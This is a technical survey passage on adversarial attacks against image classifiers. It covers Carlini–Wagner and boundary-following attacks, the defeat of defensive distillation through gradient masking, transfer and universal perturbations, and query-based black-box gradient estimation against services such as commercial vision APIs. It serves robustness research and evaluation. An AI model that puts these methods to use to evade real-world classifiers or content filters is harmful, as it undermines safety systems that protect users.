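Replacing the l2 term with ‖δ‖∞ works badly because this norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose the attack has changed one value by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The norm's gradient reduces the first change but doesn't affect the second, so the f term can increase the second. After one step the changes might be 0.49 and 0.50, and the next step reverses them. The search can keep alternating like this without making either change smaller overall.

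Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

- minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

(The printed formula omits the absolute value, but without it the penalty would limit only brightening, not darkening.) With τ = 0.45, both changes in the example exceed the threshold, so they shrink together. The threshold starts at 1. Each time the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. It stops when it can't find one. Going from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions. Each round is in effect a fixed-budget attack with a soft limit.

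### How close the adversarial examples were

Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 images from each dataset. On ImageNet they attacked Inception v3 and used only images it classified correctly. They compared their attacks with FGSM, its iterated version and DeepFool, an untargeted attack that moves the image towards the nearest estimated decision boundary. For both versions of FGSM, they searched for the smallest budget that worked. The table gives mean distances over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

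| Attack | CIFAR-10, easiest class | CIFAR-10, random class | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| DeepFool, l2 | 0.85 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, l-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Iterated FGSM, l-infinity | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) |
| FGSM, l-infinity | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) |

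The l2 attack improved more on earlier work than the l-infinity attack did. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, its perturbations had a length of 0.17, a fifth of DeepFool's. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is less than one brightness step per value. Under the l-infinity limit, iterated FGSM did about as well as the new attack and produced slightly smaller perturbations for the easiest CIFAR-10 class. The new attack's success rate was higher mainly in comparison with single-step FGSM. Iterated FGSM always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reached 98% when the target was the class the network considered least likely.

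Carlini and Wagner reached the chosen class for every ImageNet picture they tested, with changes that are very hard to see. The mean change for untargeted attacks was 0.004, or about one brightness step, while a random target class took about 1.5 steps and the least likely class about 2.6. Their claim that they could move any ImageNet picture to any class by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel is therefore slightly too strong, since flipping that bit changes a value by only one step.

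The attack is slow, however. To compare the objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each, or 200,000 per image, whereas one run of PGD usually takes 7 to 100 steps. Most of Adam's steps were unnecessary, since it came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, but even 20 runs of 1,000 steps would be slow inside a training loop. Carlini and Wagner reported that their l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but still took no more than a few minutes per image.

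Comparisons between attacks can easily miss this extra computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that counting iterations isn't enough if an attack also restarts or tunes its own constants, so their benchmark counts every forward and backward pass through the network and stops each attack at the same total.

### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Carlini and Wagner's main test was a defence that seemed to work very well. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Their version, defensive distillation, uses two networks of the same size. It also uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities:

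1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record its probabilities for each training image, for example 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

A high temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, because their gradients are proportional to 1/T. Papernot and colleagues expected this low sensitivity to persist after the temperature returned to 1, since the weights stay the same.

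Their tests seemed to confirm it. They used a sparse attack that could change at most 112 input values, and tried to get each of 100 images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted FGSM.

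One of the original measurements is a clue to the real cause. The average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, compared with 8 on the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network, but they computed with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵.

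Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes in a distilled network. During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. In their MNIST experiment, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks the logits. A lead that was 5 after division by 100 is now 500, which gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

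This was a case of gradient masking, and dividing the logits by T before the softmax restored the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, a version of the sparse attack reached a randomly chosen class for 96.4% of images.

The logit margin needs no such correction, because it never passes through the softmax. With it, Carlini and Wagner's l2 and l-infinity attacks succeeded on 100% of images on both datasets. These are the mean distances for a random target class:

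| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results, where both distances rose by about 80%. Even so, a change with an l2 length of 0.60, spread evenly, alters each value by only about 2.8 brightness steps. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the mean l2 distance. The older sparse attack, by contrast, failed more often as the temperature rose.

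Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one. Transfer reached 100% at κ = 40, twice the value needed for full transfer between two undefended networks.

FGSM still failed on distilled networks after division by T had restored the gradient. In an early version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient-sign direction performed about 10 standard deviations better than a random direction on ordinary networks, but only 1 standard deviation better on distilled ones. Distillation therefore seems to have made the gradient at the original image less useful as well as smaller.

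In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation and that it had masked the gradients. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. The variant gave some protection against small perturbations in their tests, which they called preliminary and ran only on MNIST.

### The margin inside PGD

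The logit margin soon spread beyond the penalty method. Cinà and colleagues list it among the three losses that most attacks now use, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses it in PGD because it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy. PGD has no constant c, and its steps have the same length however steep the loss is, so the uneven slope of cross-entropy does no harm. The other two problems remain, because cross-entropy can still rise without any other class scoring highest, and its gradient can still round to zero.

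The rounding problem is clearest with two classes, where cross-entropy always rises as the correct class's lead shrinks, so with exact arithmetic the two losses should lead PGD in the same direction. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. In one case, a network gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which put the probability of the wrong class at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero, and the gradient vanished as it had with distillation.

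They attacked the networks with Auto-PGD under an l-infinity limit. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-20, trained either on clearly marked and blank bubbles or on a set that also included ambiguous marks:

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear only | Logit margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
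| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 allows any picture, so an accuracy of 100% there can only mean that the attack failed. For a linear classifier and one of the two transformers, the results from the two losses differed by at most 0.2 percentage points at every budget, as expected when rounding isn't a problem.

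The margin also depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too, as Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They also got a failing cross-entropy attack to work against a defended CIFAR-10 network just by dividing the logits by a constant.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rescale the logits separately for each image before applying ordinary cross-entropy. They divide the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiply by a factor that minimises the worst-case rounding error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced stronger attacks than the logit margin, which ignores all but two of the logits. Much of the margin's advantage over cross-entropy in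 PGD therefore seems to come from avoiding rounding errors, which cross-entropy can also avoid if the attacker rescales the logits first.

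## Attacks that follow the decision boundary

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow mainly because it repeats its search for each value of the constant c. Several other attacks avoid this repetition. They use the logits and their gradients to estimate where the decision boundary lies, move the image there, and in most cases then look for a point on it closer to the original image. The best find perturbations about as small as Carlini and Wagner's with hundreds of gradient computations instead of tens of thousands.

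### Distance to a flat boundary

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, measured in whichever norm the researcher chooses. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this distance the classifier's robustness at that image. It scores a whole classifier by dividing each distance by the image's norm and averaging the results.

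A linear classifier with two classes has an exact formula. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). As with the FGSM step, a perturbation of size ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₂ under an l2 limit and ε‖w‖₁ under an l-infinity limit. Setting each of these equal to |f(x)| gives the distance:

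- l2: |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, reached by δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂²
- l-infinity: |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, reached by δ = −f(x)·sign(w)/‖w‖₁

For example, let w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1. Then ‖w‖₂ = 5 and ‖w‖₁ = 7, so the distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 in l2 and 1/7 ≈ 0.143 in l-infinity. The l2 perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), and the l-infinity perturbation lowers both coordinates by 1/7. Both reduce the score from 1 to 0.

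With more classes, the same formula gives the distance to each wrong class, using the differences in logits and weights between that class and the correct one. The nearest class isn't always the one with the second-highest logit. A class that trails by 2 logits is 0.5 away if the weight difference has length 4, while a class that trails by 3 is 0.3 away if that length is 10.

### DeepFool

DeepFool applies the linear formula to a neural network, again and again:

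1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point, and treat each logit as a linear function.
2. For every wrong class k, estimate the distance to its boundary as |Z_k − Z_y|/‖∇Z_k − ∇Z_y‖₂.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat until the predicted class changes, then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses.

The l-infinity version divides by the l1 norm of the gradient difference and changes every value by the same amount. Similar formulas cover other lp norms.

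With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, and it usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack of 2013. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM's perturbations were about five times as long as DeepFool's in l2 on the same network. The comparison was unfair to FGSM because it is designed for l-infinity, and because they used one FGSM perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured both attacks in l-infinity, FGSM's perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

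DeepFool may not find the closest crossing, because each step is the shortest one from the current point, not from the original image. Suppose that changing two values by u and v changes the correct class's lead to 6 − 2u − v − v², ignoring the limits on pixel values. At the original image the lead is 6 and falls at a rate of 2 in u and 1 in v, so DeepFool steps to (2.4, 1.2), a distance of 2.68. The lead there is −1.44, so the attack stops. It has overshot the boundary, which the same line crosses at (2, 1), a distance of 2.24. It has also gone in the wrong direction, because the nearest boundary point is about (0.77, 1.67), a distance of 1.84.

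Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, but they believed it came close. On CIFAR-10, however, Carlini and Wagner found much shorter perturbations.

### Separating direction from length

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, wanted perturbations as short as Carlini and Wagner's without the search for c. The best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so no single value would do. Their attack, DDN, works only in l2 and keeps the perturbation on a sphere of radius ε around the image:

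1. Add a step of length α to δ, in the direction that raises cross-entropy fastest.
2. If the current image already fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to length ε, then clip and round the pixel values.

The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found. The gradient steps improve the direction of δ, while ε moves back and forth across the boundary. With γ = 0.05, one decrease and one increase together multiply ε by 0.9975, so the attack keeps testing slightly shorter lengths. The researchers chose γ so that 100 decreases could shrink ε from 1 to about 0.006, short enough to find a change of one brightness step in a single value.

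The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 (54,007) | 1.45 (100) | 2.29 (98) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.133 (100) | 0.150 (25) |
| ImageNet | 0.398 (21,309) | 0.323 (100) | 0.266 (41) |

Attacking 1,000 ImageNet pictures took about 10 minutes with DDN and over 35 hours with the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool had the lowest median l2 distance on ImageNet, although it failed on 1.5% of the pictures. Rounding may explain part of DeepFool's lead, since Rony and colleagues mention rounding only for DDN. A perturbation with an l2 length of 0.3, spread evenly over the 268,203 values in each picture, changes each value by about a seventh of a brightness step.

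DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training. At an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on DDN examples had 67.6% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But that network had been trained against l-infinity attacks, so the gap is weak evidence that DDN is better than PGD for training.

### Walking along the boundary

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) presents what is usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack. It starts from an image that the network already assigns to a wrong class, such as a real photograph of something else. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point near the boundary, and the attack then walks along the boundary towards the original. It adapts an earlier attack that makes the same walk without gradients. According to Wiyatno and colleagues,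 the earlier attack can need hundreds of thousands of updates.

Let z be the current point, m the correct class's lead there, and b the gradient of m. Each step s solves a small optimisation problem:

- minimise ‖z + s − x‖_p
- subject to b·s = −m, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, and every pixel value between 0 and 1

The first condition puts the next point on the estimated boundary. (The printed version omits the minus sign.) The second condition keeps the step short enough for the estimate to stay accurate, and only r needs tuning. Versions exist for l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity.

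This helps most when the gradient near the original image is useless, as with the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer filters out small changes. On that network, the attack's median l2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, in the same order. In l2, the attack needed about as many queries to the network as DDN and far fewer than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

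The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) starts at the original image and repairs DeepFool's main fault. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, estimate the nearest boundary in the same way, but project two points onto it, the current one and the original. The next point is a weighted average:

- xₙ₊₁ = (1 − α) · proj(xₙ) + α · proj(x)

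The weight α grows with the current point's distance from the estimated boundary, up to a cap of 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. FAB also overshoots slightly to help the point cross the boundary. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. FAB works with the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms.

In the example with two values, leaving out the overshoot, the first step and the move back give (2.16, 1.08). Projecting this point onto the new estimate of the boundary gives (2.08, 0.95), which is 2.29 from the original. Projecting the original gives (1.02, 1.62), which is 1.92 away. The estimate is reliable only near the point where the attack computed it, so FAB stays close to the first projection. With α = 0.07, it moves to about (2.00, 1.00), which is 2.24 from the original, and later steps slide along the boundary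 towards the minimum.

Croce and Hein compared attacks by average robust accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five l2 budgets each. The average was 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 45.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of FAB's lead came from MNIST. Matyasko and Chau (2021) repeated the test on these networks in *PDPGD*, and FAB beat PGD by 11 points on MNIST but only 0.3 on CIFAR-10. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Croce and Hein found PGD slightly stronger than FAB in both l2 and l-infinity.

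FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the constant cancels in the distance formula. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy at 8/255, but 0.3% under FAB. However, FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, so Croce and Hein proposed a version for datasets with many classes that considers one wrong class at a time.

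*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) also splits the task into two stages, first reaching the boundary quickly and then moving along it to reduce the distortion.

### An adaptive budget for other norms

DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to exactly ε, which works poorly in other norms, especially sparse ones. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, instead treat ε as a limit, as PGD does, and project δ only when it exceeds the limit. Their attack, FMN, covers l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity. It uses the logit margin in place of cross-entropy and updates ε before each gradient step:

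- Before the first success, it sets ε to the current size of δ plus the estimated distance to the boundary, from the linear formula.
- If the current point fools the network, it reduces ε by a fraction γ, and never lets ε exceed the smallest successful perturbation so far.
- If a later point no longer fools the network, it raises ε by the fraction γ.

The fraction γ shrinks during the run, so the swings across the boundary get smaller. Under l0, the projection keeps only the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

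Pintor and colleagues tested five attacks on the two robust networks of Mądry and colleagues, allowing about 1,000 forward passes per run. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. The table shows the median l2 distance for each attack and, in brackets, the number of passes the attack needed to come within 10% of its own final value.

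| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 (67) | 4.22 (799) |
| DDN | 0.64 (13) | 1.71 (136) |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 (22) | 1.34 (24) |
| FAB | 0.66 (18) | 1.36 (60) |
| FMN | 0.61 (28) | 1.23 (94) |

FMN's lead in l2 is small and depends on the set-up. Brendel and colleagues had reached 1.15 on the same MNIST network by starting their attack from the nearest misclassified image, but in this comparison it started from a random one. With one setting for all images, DDN slightly beat FMN on CIFAR-10, 0.66 to 0.67. In l-infinity, the Brendel–Bethge attack and FMN tied on CIFAR-10 at 0.032, about 8/255, with FAB at 0.033. FMN's lead was larger in l1, where its median on CIFAR-10 was 3.04 and the next best was 3.75. Pintor and colleagues say that FMN only rivals other attacks in l2 and l-infinity, especially on robust networks. *HO-FMN* (2024) added an automatic search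 for FMN's settings.

In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Frontiers*, applied the same idea to Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Their attack, APGD_min, covers l1, l2 and l-infinity. It sets the first radius from the linear distance formula, then shrinks the radius towards the best perturbation after each success and expands it otherwise. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack can also halve the step size and restart from the closest adversarial example found so far. A single run therefore replaces a series of Auto-PGD runs at different budgets.

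### A penalty that adjusts itself

Matyasko and Chau kept the penalty but removed the outer search for its weight. Their attack minimises λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂·log(1 + e^m), where m is again the correct class's lead. After each of 500 steps, it raises λ₂ relative to λ₁ if the network still classifies the input correctly and lowers it if the network misclassifies it. They describe this as a game between two players, one choosing the perturbation and the other the penalty.

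In the proximal version, PDPGD, the gradient step considers only the classification term. A separate operation, with a threshold λ that depends on the two weights and the step size, then makes the perturbation smaller:

- l2: shorten δ by λ without changing its direction
- l1: move every change towards zero by λ, stopping at zero
- l0: set every change smaller than √(2λ) to zero
- l-infinity: lower the largest changes to a common ceiling, so that the total reduction is λ

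The last operation solves the problem that made Carlini and Wagner replace the l-infinity norm with a threshold penalty. If two values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49 and λ = 0.11, one step reduces both changes to 0.44.

Matyasko and Chau report mean distances instead of medians. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks, the mean l2 distance was 0.695 for their attack with 100 restarts, 0.715 for FAB, 0.728 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 0.751 for DDN and 0.762 for Brendel–Bethge. In l-infinity, the means were 0.0232 for their PDPGD attack, 0.0237 for FAB and 0.0250 for Brendel–Bethge. With 100 restarts, their l2 attack took an average of about 10,000 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 165 for DDN. With 10 restarts, it took 1,157 seconds and still reached a mean distance of 0.699.

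### Minimum distance or accuracy at one budget?

Minimum-norm attacks cover every budget at once, so they can show whether the ranking of networks changes as the budget grows. Suppose network A has distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 on four images, and network B has 0.2, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.4. At a budget of 0.5, A has 75% robust accuracy and B has 50%. At a budget of 1, A drops to 0% while B remains at 50%.

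Scionis and colleagues found such changes in rank among real defences. When they varied the l2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, but under l-infinity only one pair of networks had accuracy curves that crossed beyond the standard budget. Accuracy at the standard l-infinity budget may therefore be a fair guide to accuracy at somewhat larger ones, at least for the networks they tested.

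Reducing the distances to one number can also mislead. Network B has the higher median (0.75 to A's 0.6), although half of its images are misclassified at a distance of 0.3 or less. A mean over successful attacks leaves out the images where the attack failed, often the hardest ones to attack. Rony and colleagues therefore counted a failed attack as the distance to a plain grey image when computing medians, and Pintor and colleagues counted it as an infinite distance.

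A more serious problem is that a weak attack can overstate the distance by different amounts on different networks. Rony and colleagues measured two adversarially trained MNIST networks with three attacks and kept the shortest perturbation for each image:

| Network | Median l2 distance, DeepFool | Median l2 distance, best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 5.29 | 1.83 |
| Trained on DDN examples | 4.18 | 2.55 |

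DeepFool ranked the networks in the wrong order. This also weakens Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original finding that training on DeepFool examples made MNIST networks about 50% more robust, because they measured the improvement with DeepFool.

Even the exact minimum distance to the boundary describes only one direction. Two networks can have the same nearest boundary point even if one network's boundary is much further away in every other direction. The distances Paiton and colleagues measured along perpendicular directions describe the boundary more fully.

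## Attacks without access to the target's gradients

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradients of the network they are meant to fool. Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their weights private, so an outsider has to rely on a different model that they can inspect, the scores that the target returns, or only the target's final label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that Google's Cloud Vision service returned confidence scores for a few top classes, while the Google Photos app showed only labels. Queries also cost money, so their number matters as much as the size of the perturbation. At the price the paper quotes for Clarifai's content filter, a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

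### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and sends the result to the target, relying on the finding by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Repeating the gradient step often makes transfer worse, even though it strengthens the attack on the substitute.

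Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured how often adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network and three others. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows the results, where MI-FGSM is their own attack.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
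| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Each of the four networks served as the substitute against the other three. Iterated FGSM transferred worse than single-step FGSM in 10 of these 12 pairings.

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the substitute as the training data. FGSM underfits because it relies on the loss being linear over the whole perturbation budget, while iterated FGSM overfits because it follows the substitute's loss so closely that it can end at a local maximum that other networks don't share.

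MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

- gₙ₊₁ = μ·gₙ + ∇ₓ loss(θ, xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓ loss(θ, xₙ, y)‖₁
- xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

Dividing by the l1 norm stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the total change to the image never exceeds ε. The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total to keep at each step. The attack transferred best at about μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

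If the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four steps, iterated FGSM alternately brightens and darkens the value, leaving it where it started. MI-FGSM follows the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so it brightens the value at every step and uses the full budget.

Steadier directions, as in this example, also produce perturbations with a larger l2 norm, which Dong and colleagues say may help them transfer. But a larger norm can't fully explain MI-FGSM's better transfer, because FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε and still transfers less well.

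Later attacks refine the momentum. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes NI-FGSM, which first moves the image along the accumulated direction, then computes the next gradient at that point.

### More substitutes and more views

If the problem is overfitting, more varied training data should help. The "diverse input" method adds variety by transforming the image at random, for example by resizing and padding it, before computing each gradient. This favours patterns that survive small shifts over perturbations that work only when their pixels line up exactly with the substitute's filters.

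An ensemble attack instead uses several substitutes at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average and tested the result on a fourth:

| Target left out of the ensemble | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

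With three substitutes, iterated FGSM transferred better than FGSM for every target. This supports the overfitting explanation, since a peak shared by three networks is less likely to be specific to one of them. Averaging the logits worked slightly better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.

Dong and colleagues also attacked three networks trained on adversarial examples made with other models. With one ordinary substitute, MI-FGSM fooled them 8% to 26% of the time. With six substitutes, the rates were 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%. Two of those six had the same kind of adversarial training as the target, so the attacker needed to know roughly what the defence was. MI-FGSM won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017.

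A transfer attack works better the more closely the substitute resembles the target, so a failed one is weak evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested a defence that cleans each picture with a second network before classifying it. A transfer attack with a budget of 2/255, using the undefended classifier as the substitute, left accuracy at 75%, while PGD through both networks reduced it to 0%.

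### One perturbation for most images

Some perturbations carry over from one image to another as well as from one network to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single dense pattern v that changes a network's prediction on most natural pictures. Their method needs white-box access to a network and a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
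2. Take an image x from the set. If adding v already changes the prediction, go to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a small extra change that pushes x + v across the decision boundary.
4. Add this change to v, and project v back into the budget.
5. Go through the set repeatedly until v fools the network on the desired share of the images.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the budgets were 10 for l-infinity and 2,000 for l2. Each is about 4% of the average ImageNet picture's norm. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, the l2 budget would change each value by about 5.

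Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 training pictures and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, which the search had not used:

| Network | l-infinity fooling rate | l2 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

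The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes. It differs slightly from an attack's success rate, because it also counts pictures that the network already classified wrongly. A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set.

Patterns computed on one network changed the other networks' predictions 39% to 74% of the time. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern once and add it to any new picture.

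The patterns pushed most pictures towards a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the input space. Each network has many such patterns. When five were made for GoogLeNet by shuffling the sample images, no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. This variety may help explain why training against the patterns gave limited protection. VGG-F was trained for five more passes through the training data, with patterns from a fixed pool of ten added to about half the pictures. A newly computed pattern still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7% before the extra training.

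### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who can see the target's scores doesn't need a substitute, because the change in a score after a small change to the input reveals the slope. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied this idea to the Carlini–Wagner attack. For each pixel value i, ZOO makes two queries, one with the value raised by a small h and one with it lowered by h:

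- slope for value i ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 elsewhere. The objective f is Carlini and Wagner's, except that it uses log-probabilities instead of logits. Apart from rounding, both give the same margin, because the softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another.

Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries for each value, or 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore estimates and updates only 128 randomly chosen values at a time. For large pictures, it searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size. If that isn't enough, it moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

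On small images, ZOO nearly matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image, with a mean l2 distance of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box attack. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of images with a mean distance of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. Running all 1,500 allowed rounds took about 20 minutes and 384,000 queries per image.

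Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used, changes all the values at once in random directions. It draws n lists of Gaussian noise u₁ to uₙ and computes:

- gradient ≈ (1/2nσ) Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ

F is the probability of the target class, and σ sets the size of the noise. The estimate moves towards directions that raise F and away from directions that lower it. PGD then uses the sign of the estimate in place of the true gradient's sign.

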